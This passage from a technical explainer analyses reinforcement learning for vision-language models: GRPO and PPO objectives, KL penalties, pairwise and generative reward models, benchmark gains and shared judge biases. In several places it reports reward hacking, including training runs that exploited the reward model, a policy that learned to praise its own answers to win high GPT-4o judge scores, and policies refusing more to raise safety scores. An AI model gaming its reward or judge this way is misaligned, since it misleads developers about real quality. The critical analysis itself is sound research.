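where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability when the program sampled the answer. The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model.

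The first restraint is clipping. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the policy gave "newspaper" a probability of 0.10 when it produced the answer. The incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.12 if the advantage is positive, and the incentive to lower it ends at 0.08 if the advantage is negative. Right after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Clipping matters because programs often reuse a batch of answers, as Yang and colleagues did by going over each batch twice.

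Clipping restricts one step at a time, and the starting point moves with the policy. Twenty steps of 20% each would multiply a small probability by about 38. The KL penalty, by contrast, always measures from the same frozen reference model. For each token, GRPO usually estimates it as

$$D = q - \log q - 1, \qquad q = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

This term is zero if the policy and the reference model agree, and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has doubled contributes 0.19, and one whose probability has risen tenfold contributes 1.40. Yang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, which reduces the penalty for even the tenfold rise to 0.07. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so when training text models on mathematics, where a rule checks the answers. There is more reason to keep the penalty when the reward is learned.

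The objective also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long bad description is discouraged less per token than a short bad one. If a 20-token answer and a 100-token answer both have an advantage of −1, each token of the longer answer is discouraged a fifth as much.

### How PPO differs

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm. PPO uses the same clipping, but it compares an answer's reward with a predicted reward instead of with the rewards of other answers. The prediction comes from a second network, called the critic or value function, which takes the photo, the request and the answer so far as input. With the settings in the STEP3-VL-10B report and a single reward at the end of the answer, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token.

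If the critic predicts 1.01 and the answer scores 1.02, the advantage is 0.01. A small difference therefore stays small unless the program rescales the advantages afterwards. The critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically as large as the policy. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average score as the prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt as a result, and that it puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

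### What the KL penalty can hold back

How far could a single over-scored answer spread if training ran to the end? The exact solution to the reward-minus-KL objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, gives an estimate. To see why this policy is the best one, take the logarithm of the expression, solve for $r$, and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, this gives

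$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Now suppose that the reference model would write a certain bad description once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores it 1 point above every other answer. Its probability under the ideal policy is

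$$\frac{0.001\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.999}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponential is about 7.4, and the bad description rises to about 0.7% of answers. The bad description reaches half of answers at a $\beta$ of roughly 0.145. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 22,000, and the share is about 96%. The penalty therefore weakens abruptly as developers lower the coefficient, and the error goes from rare to nearly the only answer over a fairly narrow range.

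A real run may never reach that point, because the policy has to produce the bad description before training can reinforce it. With four rollouts, the chance of that happening on a given prompt in the first step is only 0.4%. But if the error is a general habit, such as adding a newspaper, it can appear on any prompt. Over 10,000 prompts with four rollouts each, a habit that appears in one of every thousand rollouts would turn up about 40 times, even if its frequency never rose.

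GRPO also departs from the formula in two ways. Programs usually differentiate the estimate $D$ directly, which doesn't give exactly the gradient of the KL penalty in the objective. More importantly, GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty as it is. For a given spread of scores, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that spread. A coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.035 on the group with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0, but like 0.00035 on the near-tied group. So the penalty is weakest relative to the scores on the prompts where the reward model sees the least difference between answers. (The calculation treats the spread as fixed, though it changes as the policy does.)

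### From pairwise verdicts to group scores

Counting wins, the usual way to turn pairwise verdicts into one score per answer, discards how much the answers differ in quality. If a judge ranks four descriptions consistently and can't declare a tie, the descriptions get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. Their advantages are then 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the descriptions are almost equally good or very different.

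The method in Generative RLHF-V, by Zhou and colleagues, keeps some of this information. Their reward model reads two answers, writes out the principles that it will apply and its reasoning, and gives each answer a score. The program runs every pair in both orders and averages the scores that each answer received:

$$S(y_i) = \frac{1}{2(N-1)}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big(s(y_i \mid y_i, y_j) + s(y_i \mid y_j, y_i)\Big)$$

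Here $s(y_i \mid y_i, y_j)$ is the score for answer $y_i$ when it comes first and $y_j$ second. Suppose there are three descriptions. The plain one scores 8 and 7 in its two comparisons with the newspaper answer, and 9 and 8 in its two comparisons with an answer that only says "A kitchen." Its final score is 8. Using both orders cancels any fixed bonus for coming first. With the default of five rollouts, each prompt takes 20 comparisons.

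Zhou and colleagues tested grouped comparison on more than 5,000 answers that human experts had rated from 1 to 5. The correlation between their reward model's scores and the human ratings was 0.43 with grouped comparison and 0.37 without it. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.46. Grouped comparison helped every model they tested, but a correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

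The way this reward model was trained also doesn't match the way it was used. In training, it received +1 if it scored the preferred answer higher and −1 otherwise, so scores of 8 and 7 received the same reward as 9 and 2. This reward didn't teach the model how large the gap should be, but the averages in the formula depend on the gaps.

The multi-response model of Yang and colleagues scores responses jointly, so there are no pairs to combine. But if four nearly identical descriptions get slightly different scores because of their positions in the sequence, GRPO will enlarge those differences. Because the order of rollouts is arbitrary, this should add noise without favouring any kind of answer.

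GRPO makes any set of scores comparative by subtracting their mean. Yang and colleagues argue that joint scoring makes updates more informative and stable because it provides a comparative signal instead of separate absolute scores, but this can't be the whole explanation. Joint scoring can help only if it makes the differences within a group more accurate, for instance by taking into account that only one of four descriptions mentions a newspaper.

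### Mixing learned and rule-based rewards

Developers of general-purpose VLMs need to train on both chart questions and open-ended descriptions, so they often combine rules with a learned reward. ByteDance's report on Seed1.5-VL describes choosing between the two by type of prompt. For mathematics and science, the team collected over a million problems with images and used a program to check whether the policy's final expression matched the known answer. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the image, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions to prevent lucky guesses. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled 16 answers per question from the model and discarded questions it always got wrong or got right more than 75% of the time. Other rules checked visual puzzles and instructions with a verifiable outcome.

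For open-ended prompts, Seed1.5-VL used a generative reward model that outputs "1" or "2" to indicate which of two answers is better. One is the policy's new answer, and the other is a reference answer, either a known correct response or the best of several that the model generated before reinforcement learning. The reward comes from the probability that the reward model assigns to its verdict token, and the reward model compares the answers in both orders to reduce position bias. Comparing eight rollouts with one reference takes 16 short runs of the reward model, while comparing every pair of rollouts in both orders would take 56.

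A good reference answer also makes some errors easier to catch. If the reference lists the oranges and the mug, even a reward model that processes the photo poorly can detect an invented newspaper in the other description by comparing the two texts. A reference written by an earlier version of the policy helps less, because it may contain the same invented object.

The Seed1.5-VL report calls this design more robust than a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, but gives no figures. *BaseReward*, by Zhang and colleagues, offers slight support: in its controlled comparison, a model of this type scored only about a point higher than a scalar one.

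As another precaution, the ByteDance team sampled a prompt less often if both the reward and the KL divergence on it rose quickly early in training, which they took as a sign that the prompt was easy. A policy that had found a flaw in the reward model could produce the same pattern, so the rule may also have reduced exploitation, although the team doesn't present it that way in its report.

STEP3-VL-10B was trained on checkable tasks, then on open-ended ones, and then on checkable tasks again. The first stage ran for 600 iterations, each with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of about 4.9 million answers. The second ran for 300 iterations with eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of about 1.2 million. For tasks such as pointing at an object, geometric rules gave lower rewards to answers farther from the correct location.

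For general visual questions, however, the checker was GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI. The report classes these rewards as verifiable because they compare the response with a known answer, but a learned model makes the comparison. It can recognise that two differently written formulas are equivalent, and it penalises correct answers with flawed reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B takes only text, so it can catch a contradiction in the reasoning more easily than a mention of a bar that isn't in the chart.

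In the open-ended stage, a generative reward model compared each rollout with an answer from a stronger model, wrote out its reasoning and gave a score. To counter reward hacking, the developers gave zero reward to any answer with a made-up reference or link and deducted points for unjustified certainty or for replying in the wrong language. Models assigned these penalties too, and the report doesn't measure how much each one helped. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a similar division, with verifiers for checkable tasks and comparison against a fixed reference for the rest.

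Zhang and colleagues report that Keye-VL uses a generative reward model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking uses different reward strategies for different kinds of data, and MiMo-VL uses separate reward models for text-only and multimodal prompts. Their own experiments support MiMo-VL's use of separate models. On text benchmarks, reward models built from ordinary language models did better than one built from a VLM, even when trained on the same text preferences.

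Training can also combine rules and learned scores on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this with their scalar reward model, BaseReward. An answer $y$ that matched the known answer got a reward of 1, and any other answer got $\sigma(r(y))$, the reward model's score scaled to between 0 and 1. A rule alone gives no signal when all the answers to a prompt are wrong, but the combined reward still ranks them.

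However, this formula can give a wrong answer almost as much reward as a correct one. Suppose one of four answers is correct and the reward model scores the others 3, 0 and −1. The rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.27, and the advantages are 1.04, 0.89, −0.59 and −1.34. With the rule alone, the correct answer would have an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The formula also depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine. If the reward model gave most answers 5 or more, nearly every wrong answer would get a reward above 0.99.

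The combination nevertheless did well in their experiment, which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. On MathVista, a mathematics benchmark with known answers, accuracy was 61.8% before training. It was 63.1% after training with the rule alone, 60.9% with BaseReward alone and 64.3% with both. On WildVision, where a judge model compares open-ended answers, the win rate started at 48.4%. It fell to 46.4% with the rule alone and rose to 54.0% with BaseReward, whether alone or combined with the rule. The MathVista differences are small enough that repeated runs might change their order, but the WildVision gap between the rule and the learned reward is less likely to be due to chance.

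## How much do models improve on open-ended visual benchmarks?

In experiments, open VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters have gained anywhere from a few points to more than 30 on open-ended benchmarks, where answers are free-form and have no single correct wording. Another model, the judge, grades nearly all of these benchmarks, so the size of a gain depends partly on what information the judge receives and which kinds of answers it tends to score higher.

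### How a free-form answer becomes a number

The benchmarks WildVision, LLaVA-Bench (in the Wild) and MMHal-Bench recur in these experiments. Yang and colleagues used a GPT-4 model as the judge for all three, but the judge's task differs by benchmark.

The WildVision benchmark has 500 prompts with images, taken from questions that people submitted to a public site for comparing VLMs. For each prompt, the judge receives the image, the question and two answers, one from the model under test and the other always from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. It depends on the opponent, so a model with a win rate of 60% would score lower against a stronger one.

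LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions about 24 images. Its judge receives a detailed written description of each image instead of the image itself, along with the question, the tested model's answer and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote from the same description. The judge rates both answers from 1 to 10. The score is the tested model's total as a percentage of the reference's total, so if the tested model's answers average 7.9 and the reference answers average 8.5, the score is 93. A score above 100 means that the judge rated the tested model's answers higher overall than the reference answers.

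If the kitchen photo were in this benchmark, the judge's only clue that the newspaper was invented would be that it isn't in the written description. But no description lists everything in a photo, so the judge can't be sure whether a missing object was invented by the model or left out by the describer.

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, a 96-question benchmark for hallucination, and published it with LLaVA-RLHF. The judge again works from text, here a list of things in the image and a human-written answer, and rates each response from 0 to 6. Responses without a hallucination get 3 or more, depending on how informative they are, and responses with one get 2 or less. The average rating can therefore rise either because the model hallucinates less often or because answers that were already accurate become more detailed.

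### Molmo2-4B before and after training

Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B against their multi-response reward model for 500 steps. Its WildVision win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, its LLaVA-Bench score from 92.4 to 97.0, and its MMHal rating from 3.98 to 4.25. If the reported batch size of 8 means eight prompts per step in total, the run used only 4,000 of the 50,000 available prompts.

These gains are moderate when measured in individual answers. The WildVision gain of 5.6 points is a net improvement on 28 of the 500 prompts. On LLaVA-Bench, if the reference answers average 8.5, the gain is about 0.4 on the judge's ten-point scale. The MMHal gain totals 26 rating points over 96 questions, equivalent to raising 13 answers by two points each.

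Some of this gain could be chance. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the selection of prompts alone. Testing both models on the same prompts cancels some of that error, and how much depends on the number of verdicts that changed. If the judge's verdict changed on 200 prompts, 114 for the better and 86 for the worse, the net gain of 28 would be about two standard errors. So training probably did raise the win rate with this judge, but the underlying gain could easily be 3 points or 8. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one result per configuration. The LLaVA-Bench and MMHal results are even less certain because those tests are much smaller.

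It is also unclear whether the trained model hallucinates less. Before training, Molmo2-4B hallucinated on 38 of the 96 MMHal questions (39.6%). For the trained model, the results table gives only the average rating, not the hallucination rate, and extra detail alone could have raised that rating.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the model kept its other abilities, using 24 standard benchmarks, 13 with images and 11 with video, that have multiple-choice questions or short answers. They say that training preserved performance on all 24. On MuirBench, where each question involves several images, the score rose from 60.5 to 60.7. The paper also reports gains of 1.8 points on EgoSchema and 1.0 on LongVideoBench, both video tests. The EgoSchema gain amounts to nine questions out of 500, so it may well be noise. Most of these benchmarks compare the answer with a known one, so a judge's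 preferences can't inflate the scores. The results are good evidence that training did little damage, but they don't measure whether the model's free-form descriptions improved.

The evaluation plan also lists three open-ended video tests graded by GPT-4 models, but the reported open-ended results cover only images. The benefit for free-form answers about video is therefore unknown, even though a major reason to score answers jointly is that it saves so much time on video.

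### Is joint scoring responsible?

Yang and colleagues also trained Molmo2-4B against a scalar reward model. The trained policy scored 55.8% on WildVision, a gain of six prompts, and 91.6 on LLaVA-Bench, slightly lower than before training. Its MuirBench score fell to 54.2. On MMHal it scored 4.17, achieving most of the improvement seen in the other trained policy, and the two are only eight rating points apart over the whole test.

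The paper attributes the difference to the comparative signal from joint scoring. It describes the policy setup as the same in both cases, but its appendix lists different settings. The run with the scalar model used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a KL coefficient of 0.02. The run with the multi-response model updated the whole language model, with twice that learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.05. A policy that can change less usually improves less, regardless of which reward model scores it.

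The researchers tried four configurations with the scalar model and reported the best one, which makes the comparison fairer. Two of the others ended in reward exploitation, and a run with cautious settings that updated the whole language model scored 53.4% on WildVision, lower than before training. These failures suggest that the scalar model was a worse reward model for training. But none of the four runs used the same settings as the multi-response run, so the gap (5.6 points against 1.2) doesn't isolate the effect of joint scoring.

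The scalar model may also have been less accurate. On reward benchmarks, the scalar design scored far below the multi-response design with Molmo2-4B as the backbone, but only slightly below it with Qwen3-VL-4B. Training a policy against each of the two Qwen-based reward models would have been a fairer test of the design.

Another experiment makes it doubtful that joint scoring is necessary. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with BaseReward, a scalar model, its WildVision win rate also rose by 5.6 points. A scalar reward model can evidently support a gain of this size, but the two experiments used different policies, prompts and numbers of rollouts, so comparing them doesn't show which design is better. BaseReward's accuracy may matter more here than whether it scores answers jointly. Training a chat model with PPO against IXC-2.5-Reward, another scalar model, also reportedly brought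 consistent improvements in instruction following and open-ended dialogue.

Yang and colleagues also cite the reward on held-out prompts as evidence for joint scoring. It rose steadily in the multi-response run and stayed flat in the scalar run. The flat curve suggests that the scalar run achieved little. The rising curve is weaker evidence, because training directly maximises this reward, which would also rise if the policy were exploiting the reward model.

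### Larger gains with a generative reward model

Zhou and colleagues report much larger improvements with Generative RLHF-V, their method of scoring rollouts by grouped comparison. In their main result, the method improved four policies by an average of 18.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a scalar reward model.

The researchers trained the reward models for helpfulness on 30,000 preference pairs from the Align-Anything dataset, whose annotation rules emphasise instruction following, clarity and informativeness. For harmlessness, they used Beavertails-V, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. A 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of the two smaller policies, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored those of the two larger ones.

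Five of the benchmarks test helpfulness. MIA-Bench checks whether an answer follows every part of a complicated instruction, LLaVA-Bench and LLaVA-Bench-Wilder compare answers with a reference, and MM-Vet and MM-Vet-v2 grade responses against known answers. The other two, MM-SafetyBench and MSS-Bench, test safety. The table gives the four policies' average score on each benchmark, calculated from the paper's individual results.

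| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO with a scalar reward model | Generative RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench | 60.0 | 61.8 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 82.4 | 86.7 | 103.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench-Wilder | 61.0 | 58.7 | 69.8 |
| MM-Vet | 55.0 | 52.4 | 60.1 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 57.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.5 | 72.6 | 81.6 |
| MSS-Bench | 49.2 | 51.1 | 57.7 |

The headline gains of 18.1% for Generative RLHF-V and 5.3% for the scalar baseline don't follow from these results in any obvious way. Averaged over all 28 combinations of policy and benchmark, Generative RLHF-V gained 14.7 points, or 32% if each gain is measured relative to the starting score. The scalar baseline gained 5.2 points with GRPO and 5.5 with PPO, so the 5.3% is probably in points and not a relative improvement.

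MM-SafetyBench alone accounts for 89% of the total gain from training with GRPO and a scalar reward model, the baseline method, and for 40% of the gain from Generative RLHF-V. It pairs harmful requests with images and counts how often the model responds safely, so a policy can raise its score a great deal by refusing more often. MSS-Bench presents the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one, so refusing both earns only about half marks. Training with the scalar model raised the MM-SafetyBench average by 32 points and the MSS-Bench average by only 2, as expected if the policy had mainly learned to refuse. Generative RLHF-V gained 41 and 8.5 points on the two benchmarks, so its policies seem to have learned somewhat more about when to refuse.

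For the quality of ordinary answers, the five helpfulness benchmarks are more informative. The average gains over the four policies, in points, were as follows:

| Training method | Mean gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|
| DPO | 2.4 |
| PPO, scalar reward model | 1.2 |
| GRPO, scalar reward model | 0.4 |
| GRPO, generative reward model without extra training | 3.4 |
| GRPO, generative reward model after supervised training | 5.1 |
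| Generative RLHF-V | 10.7 |

Reinforcement learning with the scalar reward model barely improved helpfulness, and DPO did better. Zhou and colleagues argue that scalar reward models learn mostly from the answers of instruction-tuned models, so they misjudge the unusual answers of a policy that has only been pretrained. With the scalar model and GRPO, their two pretrained-only policies, Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B, lost an average of 0.3 points in helpfulness, while the two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL policies gained 1.2. The difference is in the direction they predict, but it is small.

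The gains from Generative RLHF-V also depend on the starting model. Over all seven benchmarks, the pretrained models gained 18.7 and 16.9 points, while the instruction-tuned ones gained 13.4 and 9.7. A pretrained model has had little practice in answering as an assistant, so ordinary instruction tuning might have produced part of its improvement with less compute. The 9.7-point gain, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, is probably the most relevant to developers because that model was the strongest at the start and had already been through the usual training.

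Generative RLHF-V surpassed the baselines in 25 of 28 comparisons, though the paper says it did so consistently. One exception was the strongest policy on MIA-Bench, where DPO scored 81.6 and Generative RLHF-V scored 79.9.

In one of two further experiments on why the method works, the researchers gave the reward model the written principles that annotators had followed, both in training and in use. Its accuracy rose from 79% to 83% on the dataset it had learned from, but fell by 3 to 5 points on three other preference datasets. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL policy also scored lower, with 99.6 on LLaVA-Bench against 103.6 without the principles, and 63.8 against 72.0 on LLaVA-Bench-Wilder. So a reward model that scores better on familiar data can be worse to train against. A plausible reason is that the policy's answers differ from those in the preference data, so accuracy on unfamiliar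 answers matters more.

The other experiment varied the number of rollouts per prompt. With the trained generative reward model and grouped comparison, performance rose almost in proportion to the number of rollouts within the range tested, while with scalar reward models it improved only slightly. However, the number of written comparisons grows faster than performance. It would more than quadruple if the number of rollouts went from five to ten.

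### Do the judge and the reward model share a bias?

The score a judge model gives can rise because the answers are better or because they fit the judge's biases. If the reward model shares those biases, training will strengthen the features that the judge overvalues. Suppose both models give higher scores to descriptions with an extra plausible detail, accurate or not, and half of a 5.6-point gain comes from this bias. The before-and-after scores would be the same as if the whole gain came from better answers.

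For Molmo2-4B, the reward model and the benchmark probably measure some of the same general preferences, because both draw on GPT-4 models' judgments. About 38% of the samples Yang and colleagues used to train their reward model came from VLFeedback, LLaVA-Critic and Nectar, where GPT-4 models rated or ranked most of the answers. A GPT-4 model then graded the policy.

The training data also includes 7,198 votes from WildVision battles, in which people choose between two models' answers. These come from the same site as the benchmark's prompts, and the paper doesn't mention checking for prompts that appear in both. This is a milder concern because the votes are human and make up less than 2% of the samples, and learning what the site's visitors prefer is a legitimate way to improve answers to their questions. But since the training votes and the test prompts both come from these visitors,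 the gain may be smaller for other kinds of users.

The most obvious preference that a judge and a reward model might share is for longer answers. The judging prompt for LLaVA-Bench includes level of detail as a criterion, and MMHal gives higher ratings to more informative answers. Sun and colleagues observed that models also tend to become wordier after this kind of training. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues include answer lengths before and after training in their result tables, so readers can't tell from the tables whether the answers got better or just longer.

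The same doubt applies to the results in Generative RLHF-V. Its reward model is a VLM that reads two answers and explains which is better, and the judge in several of the benchmarks does nearly the same thing. Both may respond to confident wording or an orderly layout in ways that a scalar model, trained only to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, does not. The benchmarks would then show a larger advantage for the generative method over the scalar one than people would see. The generative model's scores correlate moderately with expert ratings, so they capture some real quality, but that comparison used existing answers, not answers from a policy trained to maximize those scores.

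When Zhou and colleagues trained for too long, they found direct evidence of a shared weakness. The policy began to praise its own answers, and the GPT-4o judge gave it very high scores. They acknowledge that training with a model as judge creates vulnerabilities in benchmarks that use similar judges, and they call for benchmarks that resist this. Their main results come from two epochs of training instead of five, which reduces the risk, but a weaker form of the same effect is still possible.

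Judges also make ordinary mistakes. In the comparison of reward models by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 67.6% of the VL-RewardBench pairs that test for hallucination, compared with 92.2% for BaseReward. On the general pairs GPT-4o scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing. If a policy trained with an accurate reward model learns to hallucinate less, a judge this inaccurate will often miss the change, so the benchmark could understate the improvement. The written descriptions and known answers in LLaVA-Bench and MMHal should make the judge's task easier than in that test, but on WildVision the judge has only the image to check responses against.

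Gains are smaller on benchmarks scored without a judge. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with BaseReward alone, its WildVision win rate rose but its MathVista accuracy did not. A model's descriptions can become clearer and more helpful without the model getting better at mathematics, but the clearest gains are on the tests where the judge's preferences most influence the score.

The natural check would be ratings by people who can see the images, but neither the Molmo2 nor the Generative RLHF-V results include any for the trained policies. Yang and colleagues have human rankings of other models' answers. Given four answers about an image, their reward model chose the one that people ranked first 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For videos, the figure was 50.7%. The reward therefore roughly tracks human preference, and at least some of the measured improvement is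 probably real. The paper does not specifically address the objection to GPT-4 as judge, but it warns that reward models can encode biases in their training data and advises users to validate them in their own domain.

The table below shows the main results. The Molmo2-4B results come from Yang and colleagues, and the BaseReward results come from Zhang and colleagues. The rest come from Zhou and colleagues and are for their individual policies on LLaVA-Bench, all trained with GRPO. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the judge version and evaluation settings can differ.

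| Policy | Reward model | Benchmark | Before | After | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | Multi-response | WildVision | 54.6 | 60.2 | GPT-4 |
| Molmo2-4B | Multi-response | LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | GPT-4 |
| Molmo2-4B | Multi-response | MMHal | 3.98 | 4.25 | GPT-4 |
| Molmo2-4B | Scalar | WildVision | 54.6 | 55.8 | GPT-4 |
| Molmo2-4B | Scalar | LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 91.6 | GPT-4 |
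| Molmo2-4B | Scalar | MMHal | 3.98 | 4.17 | GPT-4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | BaseReward (scalar) | WildVision | 48.4 | 54.0 | Judge model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | BaseReward (scalar) | MathVista | 61.8 | 60.9 | Known answers |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Scalar | LLaVA-Bench | 61.5 | 69.9 | Judge model |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Generative | LLaVA-Bench | 61.5 | 92.5 | Judge model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Scalar | LLaVA-Bench | 89.6 | 93.9 | Judge model |
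| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Generative | LLaVA-Bench | 89.6 | 103.4 | Judge model |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Scalar | LLaVA-Bench | 81.3 | 81.3 | Judge model |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Generative | LLaVA-Bench | 81.3 | 103.6 | Judge model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Scalar | LLaVA-Bench | 97.1 | 101.7 | Judge model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generative | LLaVA-Bench | 97.1 | 113.7 | Judge model |

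## What do multimodal reward models fail to see?

Most accuracy figures for reward models come from benchmarks of labelled pairs. These tests take little compute because they don't require training a policy, but a developer can't tell from one percentage whether the errors are scattered or all of the same kind.

Suppose two reward models each judge 800 out of 1,000 pairs of photo descriptions correctly. The first model's 200 errors have nothing in common, while the second model's errors are exactly the 200 pairs in which the worse description adds a plausible object that isn't in the photo, such as a newspaper on a kitchen table. Both models score 80%, but only the second makes a consistent error that a policy could learn to exploit by adding such objects to its descriptions.

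### How the benchmarks work

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs of answers for *Multimodal RewardBench* in six categories: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. For knowledge and mathematics, they sampled ten answers to each question from a single VLM and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so that differences in style between models wouldn't reveal which was correct. Experts then discarded 40% of these pairs because the supposedly correct answer rested on faulty reasoning. For captions and other open-ended requests, three annotators judged the correctness of each answer. All three agreed in only 75% of cases, even after the researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors, so some labels are debatable.

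VL-RewardBench divides its pairs into general, hallucination and reasoning categories. It reports overall accuracy and the mean of the category scores, which the largest category can't dominate. MM-RLHF-RewardBench adds a stricter score that counts a sample as correct only if the model ranks every pair of answers in that sample correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that BaseReward drops from 91.8% to 80.4% under this rule, and R1-Reward from 80.6% to 54.4%.

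Their results on VL-RewardBench show how much an average can hide:

| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 70.0 |
| R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| BaseReward | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 80.9 |

IXC-2.5-Reward and R1-Reward have nearly the same mean score, but IXC-2.5-Reward gets three in eight hallucination pairs wrong and R1-Reward only one in seven. They would probably have quite different effects on a policy that tends to invent objects.

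### Scores below guessing

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of designs, the scalar model scored 42.9% on the safety questions in Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. The safety category originally covered both bias and hateful memes, but a restrictive licence kept the meme questions out of the public release. The 42.9% almost certainly describes the 508 bias questions alone, because the scores that Zhang and colleagues list for GPT-4o and several other models match the original bias scores exactly. Each bias question pairs a picture of a person with a question that the picture can't settle, such as whether the person is rich or poor, and the reward model should prefer the answer "unclear" to an unwarranted guess.

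If the questions are independent, choosing at random would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tries. The scalar model therefore seems to have had a real but modest tendency to score a definite guess above "unclear". Some ordinary VLMs that Yasunaga and colleagues prompted to act as judges had a much stronger tendency to do so. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 20.1% on these questions and Llama-3.2-11B scored 20.9%. Both scored 50% or more on nearly every other category, so a failure to produce usable verdicts can't explain the result. They chose the guess about four times out of five. Used as reward models, they would train a policy to infer wealth from appearance.

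Low accuracy on the bias questions hardly affects the overall score, because they make up only about 11% of the public release. A judge with 20% accuracy on bias and 80% on everything else would average 73.5%, higher than the 72.0% that the best VLMs scored in the original test.

Scalar reward models can detect this problem, depending on their training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained scalar models on different datasets, the models' scores in this category ranged from 38.2% with the R1-Reward pairs to 97.7% with MMPR. A VLM prompted to choose between the answers, with no reward training, scored 77.6%. That VLM was probably the study's default backbone. If so, training on the R1-Reward pairs made the scalar model worse at a task the backbone could already do fairly well.

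A consistent error can also produce a score near 50%. On questions asking whether a meme is mean, five of the eight judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested scored between 50% and 55%. These judges may have been guessing, but if half of the memes were mean, a judge that always answered "yes" would also score 50%, and a policy trained on its verdicts would learn to call every meme mean.

Video is difficult for every model tested so far. When Yang and colleagues tested models on choosing the best of four video answers, their own reward model scored highest, at 50.7%. GPT-5 scored 50.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 49.9%, so the top models are too close to rank. At this accuracy, GRPO with four rollouts per prompt would give its largest advantage to the wrong answer about half the time. Some of those answers may be nearly as good as the best one, and the crowdworkers often disagreed with each other.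 The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors have anything in common.

### Can a reward model do well without the image?

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested whether reward models need the image, using three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from several models. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in models' answers. For POVID, the creators inserted hallucinations into good answers to make the worse ones.

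The researchers trained scalar reward models from InternVL2-8B, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, and removed the images during training, testing or both. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its training dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
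| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images lowered the score by less than 2 points on each dataset. The text alone is enough to predict nearly all the labels that a model with images can predict. In POVID, the inserted hallucinations are often descriptive details that the question didn't ask for, and a reward model can learn to mark down such details without checking them against the image. It would correctly reject the description with the invented newspaper, but it would also reject the same description if the table really had a newspaper on it.

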